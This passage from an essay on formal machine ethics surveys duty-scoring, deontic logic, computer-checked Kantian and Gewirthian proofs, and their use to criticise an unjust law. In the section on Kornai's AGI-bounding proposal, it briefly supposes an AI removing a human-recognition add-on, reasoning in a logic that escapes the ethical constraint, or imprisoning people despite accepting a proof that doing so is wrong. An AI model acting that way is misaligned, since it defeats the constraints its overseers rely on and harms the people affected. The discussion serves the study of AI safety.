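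*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) gives each action a whole number for each duty, positive if the action satisfies the duty and negative if it violates it. In the paper's examples, the numbers run from −2 to 2. In one example, a driver is speeding to get a passenger to a hospital in a medical emergency, and the car's computer could take control and slow down.

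| Duty | Computer takes control | Driver keeps control | Advantage of leaving the driver in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent a collision | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay in lane | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Respect the driver's autonomy | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Keep within the speed limit | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Prevent imminent harm to people | −1 | 1 | 2 |

The verdict is that the computer should leave the driver alone. The Andersons' program, GenEth, treats the last column as an example of how a better action compares with a worse one, and the same numbers with their signs reversed as a counterexample. GenEth starts with a principle that fits every example and counterexample, then narrows it until it fits all the examples and none of the counterexamples. If two cases have identical numbers but opposite verdicts, the ethicists must either withdraw a verdict or find a morally relevant difference missing from the numbers.

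The method derives a principle with five alternative conditions from six driving cases. For example, an action is preferable if it scores at least 1 better on either staying in lane or preventing harm. It is also preferable if it scores at least 1 better on the speed limit and no more than 1 worse on preventing harm. The hospital run shows why the proviso about preventing harm is needed.

The principle is consistent with all six cases, but it can give a contradictory result on a seventh. Suppose a driver swerves out of lane to miss a child, and the computer could take control and hold the car in its lane. On the Andersons' scale, taking control would score 2 better on staying in lane, and leaving the driver alone would score 2 better on preventing harm. Under the principle, either difference is enough to make an action preferable, so each action is preferable to the other. Anderson and Anderson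 say that more cases would refine the principle, and adding this one would presumably fix the fault.

The method has a clear advantage over arguing from first principles, because the machine can justify a decision by citing the cases it is based on. It is much less suited to challenging a law. The Andersons say that machines should not make decisions where ethicists have reached no consensus, and that people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how people should treat one another. Laws mostly govern how people treat one another. A consensus can also be wrong, and a program that learned from the ethicists of a slave society would repeat their errors, as Good's machine would.

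Ethicists' verdicts are evidence for an axiom only if ethicists have better moral judgment than other people. Mintz-Woo (2025) argues in *How moral philosophers can help society* that ethicists can help other people choose between moral theories because they are well placed to understand those theories. This role does not require better judgment, and it does not make ethicists' agreement proof of an axiom.

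### Axioms from a single goal

A system could instead have one substantive moral axiom, such as "maximise welfare", and derive everything else from it. That axiom is a form of consequentialism, the view that only the consequences of actions make them right or wrong. Its main rival is deontology, which holds that some acts are wrong even when they have the best consequences. In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Caspar Oesterheld argues that machine ethics should adopt consequentialism because deontology cannot be made precise.

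Deontologists typically distinguish direct from indirect consequences, doing harm from letting it happen, and intended results from those only foreseen. Oesterheld points out that even they identify wrong acts by their consequences. Nobody thinks it wrong in itself to raise an arm and bend a finger, but it is wrong if the hand holds a gun pointed at somebody. Deontologists therefore have to say which consequences count as part of the act. People decide this by intuition, ignoring results that are distant in time, space or the chain of causes, but a machine might not think in causal chains at all. Oesterheld concludes that the distinctions are "not universally, coherently formalizable". He adds that victims don't care about an agent's intentions, just as people don't care whether a thunderstorm has good intentions.

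A deontologist can answer that the argument shows only that the distinctions are difficult, which doesn't make them incoherent. Courts have no perfect definition of intent, but they still decide whether a killer intended a death or merely foresaw it. Logicians have also written Kantian duties in formal languages. Some deontological rules are easy to state. For example, "Never punish people for what someone else did" requires a definition of punishment but no theory of distant consequences.

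Consequentialism also needs definitions. Oesterheld rejects pleasure as the goal because he thinks it impossible to define for every kind of agent without appealing to preferences. He favours preference utilitarianism, which aims to satisfy everyone's preferences, and extends it on a sliding scale to mice, bacteria and even objects we call inanimate. He admits that someone still has to define an object's preferences. Even a precise definition would not be evidence that the theory is true, since the rule "Always obey the head of state" is easier to formalise than either theory.

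Preference utilitarianism is also a weak basis for arguing against unjust laws, because somebody usually wants them. When critics say that it would lead a machine to do something terrible, Oesterheld replies that the machine will not do it if nobody wants it, but that reply does not cover a law that people want. If ten million people strongly want to enslave ten thousand, the machine has to add up preferences before it can object, and the total may favour the enslavers. A defender can answer that the slaves' preferences are far stronger, but whether they outweigh the enslavers' preferences still depends on the numbers. A defender can also answer that the machine should ignore malicious preferences, but that adds a moral axiom.

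Oesterheld does not claim to have discovered a moral fact. He rejects moral realism and compares ethics with set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, which mathematicians rebuilt on explicit axioms after implicit assumptions had led to trouble. Ethics could likewise adopt axioms on which everybody can agree. In set theory, he says, an axiom such as the existence of the empty set is not really open to debate, because no useful set theory could do without it. "Maximise the satisfaction of preferences" is very much open to debate, and people manage to reason about right and wrong without it. (The economist John Harsanyi derived a related principle from assumptions about rational choice, and Gewirth's argument from agency looks for an axiom that nobody who acts can do without.)

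### How far philosophers disagree

The most recent PhilPapers survey gives some idea of how far philosophers are from agreeing on axioms. In October and November 2020 it invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. Each percentage is the share of those answering a question who accepted or leaned towards a view, and they could choose more than one.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Which normative theory? | Virtue ethics 37%, deontology 32%, consequentialism 31% |
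| Are there moral truths independent of what people think? | Moral realism 62%, anti-realism 26% |
| Does morality rest on general principles? | Generalism 55%, particularism 34% |
| Push one man off a footbridge to save five? | Don't push 56%, push 22% |

Virtue ethics, the most popular theory, is based on what a person of good character would do. Among the philosophers who chose a single theory, 25 per cent chose it, 21 per cent chose consequentialism and 20 per cent chose deontology. A machine that reasoned from any one of the three would start from premises that most of these philosophers do not favour. Particularists would object to all such machines, because they doubt that any set of general principles captures what makes acts right or wrong.

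Most of the respondents are moral realists, who think that there are moral truths, but they disagree about which moral theory is true and even about what moral truths are. On a more detailed question, 32 per cent favoured naturalist realism, on which moral facts are part of the natural world, and 27 per cent favoured non-naturalism, on which they are not.

None of this shows that there are no true axioms. If two philosophers contradict each other about the footbridge, at least one is wrong, but the other may be right. Most geologists rejected continental drift for decades, even though the continents were moving. An anti-realist can reply that geologists eventually settled the matter with measurements, whereas moral philosophers have no agreed way to settle their disagreements, as we would expect if there were no moral truths to find. That argument is reasonable, but bias, self-interest and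 the difficulty of the questions could also explain why the disagreement lasts.

The disagreement is stronger evidence against the claim that an axiom is self-evident. By Sidgwick's test, an axiom fails if people whose judgement is as trustworthy as one's own deny it, and each of the three theories has many well-informed opponents. The sample is also narrow, since fewer than a quarter of those invited completed the survey and most of them worked in English-speaking countries or published in English.

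Philosophers agree more about some practices than about moral theories. In the PhilPapers survey, 75 per cent of those who answered considered capital punishment impermissible and 18 per cent considered it permissible. A critic of a death penalty law could find allies among people who would reject one another's axioms.

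## Writing moral rules in a formal logic

The argument against the Hostage Decree must be written in symbols before a proof assistant can check it, and the ordinary symbols for "and", "not" and "if" can't express "ought". Deontic logic adds the missing operators. The Austrian philosopher Ernst Mally published the first formal system in 1926, but Lokhorst, Centrone and Minari (2026) explain in *Mally's Deontic Logic* that it implies a thing is obligatory if and only if it is the case. If the police had imprisoned a family, it would follow that they ought to have done so, and nobody could use the system to fault a government.

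McNamara and Prakken, in *Introduction*, date the modern subject from a 1951 paper by the Finnish philosopher Georg Henrik von Wright. The system that grew out of it, standard deontic logic, uses the same kind of model as Russell's proof of Hume's Law, with "best" worlds in place of "superb" ones. O*p*, "it ought to be that *p*", is true when *p* holds in all of them, and something is permitted when it holds in at least one. Two principles matter here:

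- If O*p* and O(*p* → *q*), then O*q*. Every best world contains *p*, and every best world that contains *p* also contains *q*.
- Nothing is both obligatory and forbidden. Logicians call this axiom D, and it amounts to assuming that there is at least one best world.

*Automated Reasoning for Robot Ethics* (Furbach, Schon and Stolzenburg, 2015) used this logic to compare four ethical codes for two hospital robots, one that could end a patient's life support and one that could delay pain medication. A theorem prover took about 2.6 seconds to show that a code forbidding both acts guarantees the outcome the researchers had already specified as best.

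### Chisholm's puzzle

Standard deontic logic fails for duties that arise when someone violates another duty. Laws contain many such duties, since fines, damages and compensation all presuppose a wrong. The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm described the problem in 1963, with an example about a man who ought to help his neighbours but doesn't. Four sentences of the same form as his apply to a family held under the Hostage Decree. In these sentences, *f* means "the government leaves the family free" and *c* means "the government pays the family compensation".

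1. The government ought to leave the family free: O*f*.
2. It ought to be that if the government leaves the family free, it pays them no compensation: O(*f* → ¬*c*).
3. If the government does not leave the family free, it ought to pay them compensation: ¬*f* → O*c*.
4. The government does not leave the family free: ¬*f*.

A critic of the decree could believe all four without any sense of confusion. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* works through a version about a broken promise, and the same steps apply here:

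5. From 1 and 2, the government ought not to pay compensation: O¬*c*.
6. From 3 and 4, the government ought to pay compensation: O*c*.
7. By axiom D, 5 and 6 cannot both be true.

So the system is inconsistent, and in classical logic an inconsistent system can prove any statement. Let P be the statement that the government both ought and ought not to pay. Lines 5 and 6 prove P, so they also prove "P or the decree is just", because an "or" statement needs only one true half. Axiom D proves that P is false, so the other half must be true, and the decree is just. The same steps with "unjust" in place of "just" prove that the decree is unjust. A machine using this system could produce a formally correct proof of whichever verdict its owner preferred.

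Dropping axiom D doesn't help much, although people who believe in real moral dilemmas might want to drop it anyway. Lines 5 and 6 would still require that the government both pays and doesn't pay in every best world. No such world exists, so the set of best worlds is empty, and any statement is true of every member of an empty set. Everything therefore becomes both obligatory and forbidden, including letting the family go.

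Rewriting line 2 as *f* → O¬*c*, to match line 3, causes a different problem. In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false, so the new line 2 follows from line 4 alone, and so does "if the government leaves the family free, it ought to shoot them".

### Duties that depend on circumstances

The logicians José Carmo and Andrew Jones built a dyadic deontic logic, in which the obligation operator takes two statements instead of one. O(*c*/¬*f*) means that *c* is obligatory wherever ¬*f* is a fixed fact and *c* is possible. Lines 2 and 3 become O(¬*c*/*f*) and O(*c*/¬*f*), which have the same form but describe different circumstances.

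To derive a plain duty from these, Carmo and Jones distinguish what is fixed given the decisions people have made from what would be fixed whatever they decided. Suppose the government has decided to hold the family, though it could have decided otherwise, and has not yet decided whether to pay them. The logic then yields an ideal obligation to leave the family free and pay nothing, and an actual obligation to pay. These obligations don't contradict each other because they use separate operators, and the system also records that the government has violated its ideal obligation. It also avoids the odd conclusion, which standard deontic logic reaches even without axiom D, that the government ought to leave the family free and also compensate them for their imprisonment.

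The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that it is unclear whether ideal or actual obligations should guide action. The government can't follow both. If only actual obligations count, a government can escape any action-guiding duty to release its hostages by firmly resolving to keep them. A critic would then have to argue from the ideal obligation. The encyclopedia also doubts that "ought" has two meanings here, since the two duties seem to differ only in when they are in force.

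### Legal duty and moral duty

Separate operators also help describe an unjust law. Let L mean "the law requires that" and M mean "morality requires that", and let *h* be "the police imprison the rebel's family". The decree gives L*h*, and the critic's moral axioms give M¬*h*. Axiom D applies to each operator separately, so the two statements are consistent. Together they mean that the law requires something morality forbids, and a designer could define an unjust law as one that creates this conflict. Leibniz's virtuous man, who obeys every law and harms nobody, would have a legal duty to hand over the fugitive and a moral duty not to.

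The contradiction returns if the designer adds that morality requires whatever the law requires, because L*h* then implies M*h*, which conflicts with M¬*h*. Somebody has to decide how far people have a moral duty to obey the law, since the logic is compatible with many answers. M¬*h* also has to come from a moral axiom, because the logic alone doesn't imply it.

Laws can also conflict with each other. Suppose the constitution forbids imprisonment without trial and the Hostage Decree orders it. In *A Deontic Logic for Programming Rightful Machines*, Wright argues from Kant's philosophy of law that a logic for legal duties should expose such conflicts rather than work around them, so that people can qualify the rights and duties that produced them. A critic could then show, without using any moral premise, that the law contradicts itself, but the government could respond by amending the constitution.

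### Conclusions that can be withdrawn

Suppose a machine starts from the premise that a law is unjust whenever it punishes people for what someone else did. It must then conclude that fining parents for their child's vandalism is unjust. Most moral rules have exceptions like this, and nobody can list them all in advance. A defeasible logic allows a weaker premise, that such laws are *normally* unjust. People reason defeasibly when they keep the right to retract a conclusion after learning more (Strasser and Antonelli, 2024, *Non-monotonic logic*). A machine might conclude that the Hostage Decree is unjust, then withdraw that conclusion on learning that the police arrest only relatives who hid the rebel.

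A machine acting in the world probably needs a logic that can handle contradictions. Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021), in *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, consider a machine that must solve an ethical problem using reports from other machines. One may report that something is true, another that it is false, and a third that nobody should believe either claim. The machine may have to decide before it can find out who is right. They therefore want a reasoner that resolves contradictions where it can and tolerates the rest without inferring every statement from them.

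Conclusions drawn in a defeasible logic are no longer irrefutable. In classical logic, new premises never remove an old conclusion, so anyone who denies Euclid's conclusion that there is no largest prime has to reject one of his assumptions. An opponent of a defeasible argument can instead accept every premise and add another that defeats the conclusion. For example, the government can agree that laws like the Hostage Decree are normally unjust, but claim that an emergency makes this one an exception.

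A defender can argue that the reasoning may still be beyond dispute. Bringsjord and his co-authors want every step to follow an explicit rule, so that a computer can check an argument by analogy as strictly as a deduction. The computer could then confirm with certainty that the verdict follows from the information so far under those rules. That is useful in court, because the government would have to show that there is an emergency and that emergencies are an exception. But the machine needs another moral rule to decide whether an emergency excuses taking hostages.

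Bringsjord's group leaves the choice of moral rules to people. Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006), in *Toward a general logicist methodology for engineering ethically correct robots*, proposed that robots should perform only actions they can prove permissible in a deontic logic that humans select. The 2021 paper describes the method in four steps: choose an ethical theory, automate proofs in it, build the reasoner into the robot's operating system so that other software can't override it, and put the system in a physical robot. The theory could be utilitarianism, obedience to divine commands or a dictator's code, and the robot would follow any of them with the same reliability.

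### Kant's test as a program

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) seemed to offer a way to get moral rules without choosing them. Under his universal law test, you may act only on a maxim, a personal principle of action, that you could also will everyone to follow. Suppose someone plans to borrow money by falsely promising to repay it. If everyone who needed money did this, nobody would believe such promises, so the plan would fail. The test needs no list of forbidden acts, and it identifies wrongdoing by finding a contradiction, a task computers are good at.

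According to *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Manna and Nath, 2021), the philosopher Thomas Powers thought rule-based ethics suited machines because rules are mostly "computationally tractable", and because a machine that concludes it ought to do something will simply do it. Powers's *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2006) considers three views of how Kant's test for moral rules works. The simplest is a consistency check, with actions deduced straight from facts. But "I will make a false promise to get money" contains no contradiction until someone adds facts about how trust works, and one broken promise doesn't destroy trust. So the machine may need defeasible common-sense reasoning, or a procedure like the one people use to revise a whole set of beliefs when something doesn't fit.

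Manna and Nath reply that no machine could be a genuine Kantian agent, because it follows its program and has no choice. It would be like Kant's shopkeeper, who charges everybody a fair price because that is good for business. They may be right about the machine's moral worth, but the machine only needs a good argument to criticize a law.

In *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, Hooker and Kim try to derive moral principles from what makes reasons coherent. They object to the Andersons' method of scoring duties, partly because of a case in which a company has an innocent manager jailed to raise its share price. If ten thousand shareholders each gain one point, the violation of her autonomy must score −10,001 to outweigh their gains, but if there is only one shareholder, −2 is enough. Hooker and Kim see no reason why the weight given to her autonomy should depend on how many people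 profit.

Hooker and Kim begin their own argument with the claim that every action has the form "if these reasons apply, do this". If the reasons justify the act for me, they justify it for anyone to whom they apply. So I must be able to rationally believe that I could still act on my reasons if everyone who had them did the same. A thief who steals a watch because he wants one and can get away with it fails this test, because shops would lock up their watches if everyone with those reasons stole. They add a principle of joint autonomy, which forbids plans that interfere with other people's coherent plans, and a principle that requires the agent to maximise utility among the plans that pass the other two tests.

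Joint autonomy looks promising against the Hostage Decree, since prison interferes with nearly everything the family planned to do. But prison also interferes with a murderer's plans, and few people want to condemn every prison. Hooker and Kim allow interference when the person has given informed consent. A defender of the principle might therefore say that the murderer knew the penalty and accepted the risk, while the rebel's sister did nothing, but this stretches the idea of consent a long way.

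The derivation also has a gap. Hooker and Kim argue that rules for agents in general are rational only if none interferes with another. But two passengers can both run for the last seat on a bus, and neither plan seems irrational. The requirement that plans not conflict seems to be a separate moral axiom, though an attractive one.

### What Singh's program proves

Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, turned the universal law test into about 100 lines of code for the proof assistant Isabelle, using Carmo and Jones's logic as the base. A maxim has three parts, as in "When I am short of cash, I will falsely promise to repay a loan, to get easy money". The main definitions are:

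- **Maxim:** circumstances C, an act A and a goal G.
- **Willing:** a person wills the maxim if, in every possible world where C holds, that person does A.
- **Effective:** the maxim is effective if the person achieves G exactly when he or she wills it.
- **Universal law test:** if the maxim would not be effective when everyone willed it, it is prohibited.

Isabelle's tools showed that the test does not already follow from the base logic and that adding it creates no contradiction. However, the system is inconsistent without a restriction that Singh discovered while writing the code. The circumstances must not already imply the act or the goal, as they do in "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast in order to eat breakfast".

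Singh wrote eight tests of whether the program behaves as Kantian ethics should. For example, obligations must never contradict each other, an obligation on one person must apply to others, and the program must be able to prohibit both acts that depend on a convention, such as promising, and natural acts, such as killing. The program passed all eight. A 1976 formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the base logic alone passed none. The program's score is weaker evidence than it looks because Singh used the same tests to guide its development.

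The program also proves that lying is prohibited and joking is permissible. The proofs assume that if everyone utters a given falsehood, nobody will believe it. They also define a lie as a falsehood whose goal requires someone to believe it, and a joke as a falsehood whose goal does not. The proofs are correct, but their conclusions depend mostly on how lies and jokes are defined.

In a famous example from Kant, a murderer comes to the door and asks where his intended victim is hiding. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that you may lie, because a murderer who conceals his purpose is lying too, and lying to a liar would still work if everyone did it. Singh's program also proves that the lie is permissible, but without Korsgaard's main reasoning. According to a note in the code, the assumptions about what the murderer believes are too weak to produce a prohibition, so the proof doesn't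 use them.

A person still has to state the maxim, and can cheat by making it too narrow. In Singh's example, a man plans to lie for easy money, but only when his name is John Doe. His maxim passes the test because very few people are called John Doe. Singh admits that nobody has a general method for deciding which circumstances are relevant, and suggests that future systems might use rules of thumb or machine learning. Hooker and Kim require the plan to be as general as the agent's real reasons, which somebody still has to work out. For example, an ambulance driver who uses the siren because he is late for a meeting with his boss probably has the broader reason that being on time matters to him.

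Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, leaves circumstances out of the maxim to prevent this kind of tailoring. In Olson's logic, an agent imagines acting on a maxim in a world where everyone with the same purpose acts on it too, and the act is impermissible if a contradiction follows. One proof concerns Karli, who makes a false promise to get money for travel:

1. Someone else also wants travel money, so in the imagined world someone makes a false promise.
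2. People believe promises to repay only if nobody makes false ones, so nobody believes any.
3. A promise brings in money only if the other person believes it, so Karli's promise will not get her the money.
4. By acting on her maxim, Karli is committed to the view that it will.

The argument is valid but not sound. The premise in step 2 implies that a single false promise anywhere destroys all trust in such promises, but people keep lending money despite many false promises. Olson says that future versions will need quantifiers such as "few" and "most", which is the difficulty Powers had noticed. Leaving out circumstances also does not remove the need for judgement. Olson points out that a murder described as destroying "a collection of cells" may be classed as permissible.

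Whether Singh's test prohibits the Hostage Decree depends on how the minister's maxim is worded. Suppose it is "When a rebel escapes, I will imprison his family, to make him give himself up". If every government did this, rebels would still care about their families, so the threat would still work and the test would not prohibit it. A critic could say that the minister's real purpose is to hold power securely. If everyone who wanted secure power took hostages, the minister's own family would be in danger, and the maxim would defeat itself. Olson's proof against murdering a rival for a job works this way, because the murderer's stated purpose is to possess the job *securely*. The minister can avoid the contradiction by denying that security was his purpose, and the program cannot check whether he is lying.

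### Trying the same argument in different logics

Someone who wants to know whether a verdict depends on the choice of logic can try the argument in several logics. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (Benzmüller, Parent and van der Torre, 2019) describes a framework for this called LogiKEy. Its three layers contain, from bottom to top, a logic or combination of logics, a moral or legal theory written in that logic, and particular cases. If a case produces an absurd result, the user can change the theory or the logic.

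Isabelle has no built-in operator for obligation, so LogiKEy defines one in higher-order logic, a very expressive language that Isabelle already supports. A sentence such as "the police imprison the family" becomes a function that assigns true or false to each possible world. "It ought to be that *p*" can then mean that *p* is true in every world that is ideal relative to the present one. To try another deontic logic, the user rewrites the definitions and keeps the same theorem provers. LogiKEy's two main case studies are a set of European data-protection rules, including duties that arise when someone breaks another rule, and Gewirth's argument for the Principle of Generic Consistency, which uses an extended dyadic logic.

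A government or its critics could use this flexibility to search for a logic that gives the answer they want. A critic can guard against the charge of having done so by running the argument in every logic that handles Chisholm's sentences without contradiction. If the decree comes out unjust in only one of them, the choice of logic is a premise the government can reject, but if it comes out unjust in all of them, the government has to attack the definitions or the moral axioms in the middle layer.

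## Deriving rights from agency: Gewirth's argument and its computer-checked proof

Formal logic can derive conclusions from a moral premise, but it cannot supply the premise. The American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004) thought he could derive one from action itself. In *Reason and Morality* (1978), he argued that anyone who acts for a purpose contradicts himself unless he accepts that every agent has rights to freedom and well-being. An agent here is a being that acts, or could act, voluntarily for purposes it has chosen. Rejecting the conclusion is itself an action, so if the argument works, an official cannot reject it without contradicting himself. Critics and defenders have debated the argument in three anthologies, and in 2018 two researchers published a version whose validity they had verified with the proof assistant Isabelle.

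### From purposes to rights

Gewirth starts with an agent who may have no moral views at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* mentions a burglar, whose reasoning would run as follows:

1. I am acting for a purpose, which is to steal some silver.
2. My purpose is good. ("Good" means only that it is worth achieving by my own standards, which need not be moral or even sensible.)
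3. Whatever my purposes are, I need freedom and well-being to achieve them.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, and I must have them.
5. So other people ought not to interfere with them, which means that I have a right to them.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent with purposes, so every agent has it.

Freedom means controlling one's behaviour through informed and unforced choice. Well-being has three levels. Basic well-being covers life, health, food and shelter. "Nonsubtractive" well-being means keeping one's abilities, which theft, slander and broken promises reduce. "Additive" well-being covers whatever expands those abilities, such as education and income. The burglar therefore ends up admitting that the householder has a right not to be robbed.

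In step 5 the burglar makes only a prudential claim, meant to protect his own interests. It becomes a moral claim in step 6, when he has to extend it to everyone. He might try to stop this by saying that his right comes from being cleverer than the householder. Gewirth answers that the burglar would then have to give up the right if he became stupid. But he would still be an agent who needed his freedom, so by step 5 he would still have to claim the right. Being an agent must therefore be enough to justify the claim.

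The result, which Gewirth called the Principle of Generic Consistency (PGC), is that every agent must respect all agents' rights to freedom and well-being. It also requires agents to help people who cannot secure these goods for themselves, unless the helper would lose something comparable.

The PGC resembles the golden rule, but it closes a gap in Gensler's version. Gensler's test depends on what a person consents to, so a fanatic who would willingly go to prison for his brother's rebellion can pass it. Gewirth's argument avoids this problem by relying on what a person needs, since even someone who wants to give up his freedom needs some freedom to do so.

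Gewirth called his method "dialectically necessary". It is dialectical because each line states what an agent must accept from his own point of view, rather than what is true. It is necessary because the agent must accept it whatever he wants. A slaveholder could escape an argument against him that starts from his belief in the Bible by changing his religion, but he could escape Gewirth's premises only by ceasing to act.

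Gewirth also uses this method to avoid the is–ought gap. He starts from value judgements that every agent makes, rather than from the fact that people act, and asks what else those judgements commit the agent to. His conclusion is strictly that every rational agent must hold that all agents have rights, which is weaker than saying that all agents have them. Gewirth thought this made no practical difference, since a person has no better guide to what he ought to do than what he must logically accept that he ought to do.

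### When rights conflict

The rights of two agents can collide, and Gewirth gives three criteria for such cases:

- People may use force against someone who violates others' rights, but no more than they need to stop him, and they may punish him in proportion to the violation.
- The right to whatever an agent needs more in order to act takes priority. A passer-by must ruin his clothes to save a drowning child, and a state may tax the rich to provide basic health care for the poor.
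- Officials may interfere with people's freedom to uphold institutions that the PGC itself requires, as a judge does by sending a murderer to prison.

These criteria explain why a state may imprison a murderer but not a rebel's sister, because only the murderer has violated anybody's rights. This difference was hard to explain with Hooker and Kim's principle of joint autonomy. The criteria are less helpful when innocent people have equal needs, as when two shipwrecked sailors reach a plank that can hold only one of them and each needs it to stay alive.

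Gewirth also held that some rights are absolute. In his example, terrorists threaten to destroy a city with nuclear weapons unless a lawyer named Abrams publicly tortures his own mother to death. Gewirth says that Abrams must refuse, even though comparing needs alone would seem to favour the thousands of citizens. He also says that Abrams is not responsible for the deaths that follow, because the terrorists' free choice to use their weapons comes between his refusal and the deaths.

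As a general rule, this "Principle of the Intervening Action" seems to excuse too many people. A guard who unlocks an armoury for a mob could also point out that the mob freely chose to shoot. Most people would blame the guard, so the principle needs an exception for people who wrongly make the harm possible. To apply that exception, one must already know that unlocking the armoury was wrong and that refusing to torture was not.

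### A theorem to restrain machines

In *Bounding the impact of AGI* (2014), András Kornai, a researcher at the Hungarian Academy of Sciences, proposed using Gewirth's argument to make artificial general intelligence (AGI) safe. By AGI he means machines at least as autonomous and rational as people. He wants a bound, a guarantee that rules out the worst outcomes, rather than a complete ethics that settles every case.

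He illustrates the difference with a library. Suppose someone wants to keep the best five hundred of a thousand books, using a computer that can assess a billion selections a second. The exact number of possible selections is tedious to calculate, but it is easy to show that it exceeds 4⁵⁰⁰/1001. Checking that many would take more than 10²⁸⁹ seconds, far longer than the universe will last. The estimate is crude, but it is enough to show that checking every selection is infeasible, and it is simple enough to leave little room for error. Kornai hopes that the PGC can likewise rule out catastrophe without anyone having to define human values or specify what the machine should maximise.

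He sets the required reliability by comparison with natural disasters. Mass extinctions happen about once every hundred million (10⁸) years. If a machine performs at most 10⁵⁶ logical operations a year, and any error might be the fatal one, it can match nature's safety record only by making no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ operations. (Kornai derives the figure of 10⁵⁶ from the shortest meaningful interval in physics, the Planck time. One operation per Planck time is actually about 10⁵¹ a year, so his target is stricter than his reasoning requires.)

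No physical lock could be that reliable, since physicists know even the best-measured constants to only about twelve digits. Kornai concludes that the guarantee must be mathematical and the proof must be simple. He counts at least three serious errors in about three million mathematics and physics papers, or at least one in a million. He would trust his life to Sylow's first theorem, a basic result about finite groups that two people checked by computer in two weeks, but not to a proof spread over 20,000 pages. Gewirth's presentation takes 380 pages, so Kornai calls for a formal version.

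Kornai concedes that even a flawless proof would leave three difficulties. A machine might accept the PGC but not recognise human beings as agents, just as people have often declared their enemies subhuman to deny them rights. Because the machine could remove any add-on device for identifying humans, Kornai would build the ability deep into it or prove that every agent ought to have it, though he has no such proof.

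An agent may also notice that it is contradicting itself and not care. Kornai observes that people say "I know I shouldn't, but" before eating cheesecake. He quotes the American philosopher Robert Nozick, who wrote that someone willing to be called irrational "can skip away happily maintaining his previous belief". Kornai hopes that more rational machines would restrain the less rational ones.

The remaining difficulty is that a machine might reason in a different logic, in which the proof fails. Kornai would like a theorem showing that any logic that can prove more than the one used for Gewirth's argument also proves the PGC. A machine could then escape the PGC only by becoming worse at reasoning. He does not prove this theorem either, and says that without it the programme amounts to studying machines that submit to ethics voluntarily.

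A deeper problem with the plan is that proving an act wrong does not make it impossible. Kornai compares the PGC with the theorem that nobody can square the circle with ruler and compass, which constrains every machine whatever its goals. A machine cannot square the circle because nothing it could draw would count as doing so. But it can easily imprison an innocent person, even if, like the machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, it accepts a proof that this is wrong.

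### The proof in Isabelle

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, carried out the formalisation that Kornai had asked for. They used an extended version of Carmo and Jones's logic, in which obligations depend on circumstances. The most important definition is that of a right:

Right(a, F) means O(∀b ¬Interferes(b, F(a))).

Here F(a) means "a has freedom and well-being" and O means "it ought to be that". In words, Anna has a right to freedom and well-being if it ought to be that nobody interferes with her having them.

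The main axioms, slightly simplified, are below. The symbol ◇ means "it is possible that", ◇ₐ means "as things stand, it is still possible that", and □ means "it is true from every standpoint that". The formula O(P/Q) means that P ought to be the case in circumstances Q.

| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Purposes | Acts(a, P) → Good(a, P) | An agent regards any purpose it acts for as good |
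| Means | Good(a, P) ∧ Needs(a, M, P) → Good(a, M(a)) | If an agent regards a purpose as good and needs something for it, it regards having that thing as good |
| Need | Needs(a, F, P) | Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose |
| Contingency | ◇F(a) ∧ ◇¬F(a) | Anyone could have freedom and well-being, and anyone could lack them |
| Good to ought (added) | ◇P → O(P/□Good(a, P)) | If something is possible, it ought to be, given that someone necessarily regards it as good |
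| Ought implies ought to can (added) | O(P) → O(◇ₐP) | If something ought to be, it ought to remain possible |
| Interference (added) | ∃b Interferes(b, P) ↔ ¬◇ₐP | Somebody interferes with something exactly when it is no longer open |
| Essential agency (added) | Agent(a) → □Agent(a) | Whoever is an agent is an agent from every standpoint |

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller defined the □ themselves, building on the American philosopher David Kaplan's logic for words such as "I" and "now". Kaplan counts a sentence as valid if it is true whenever anybody says it. "I am here now" is valid in this sense, even though the speaker could have been somewhere else. The □ turns this kind of validity into a kind of necessity, which represents what Gewirth thought every agent must accept from their own point of view.

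In outline, the proof runs:

1. I act for a purpose, so I regard it as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being for every purpose, so I necessarily regard them as good.
3. So it ought to be that I have them (good to ought).
4. So it ought to remain possible for me to have them (ought implies ought to can).
5. So it ought to be that nobody interferes with my having them (interference).
6. This is what a right is, and "I" could be anyone, so every agent has the right.

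The version published in October 2018 proved that each agent must say "I have a right to my freedom and well-being". This result is compatible with each agent claiming the right only for himself. In April 2019, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller added a stronger version, in which each agent must say that every agent has the right.

Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) report in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* that an ordinary laptop can check the whole proof in under a second. To show that the axioms do not contradict each other, they used a program called Nitpick to search for a model, a miniature universe in which all the axioms are true. Nitpick found one with a single individual and two possible worlds. The model needs two worlds because freedom and well-being must be present in one and absent in another. Although this model proves that the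 axioms are consistent, it contains only one individual, so it is a poor test of a theory about how people should treat one another.

Two of the added axioms are considerable simplifications. The interference axiom implies that if an earthquake traps a man so that he can no longer be free, somebody is interfering with him. The axiom about essential agency implies that if Anna counts herself as an agent, everybody else must count her as one too. Within the formal system, this axiom rules out by assumption Kornai's worry that machines might not recognise us as agents.

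"Ought implies ought to can" is easier to defend. Gewirth himself wrote that if he ought to do something, he ought to be free to do it, and nobody ought to prevent him. A critic might still object that someone who ought to keep a promise has no claim on everyone else to keep the roads clear for him.

### From "good for me" to "others ought"

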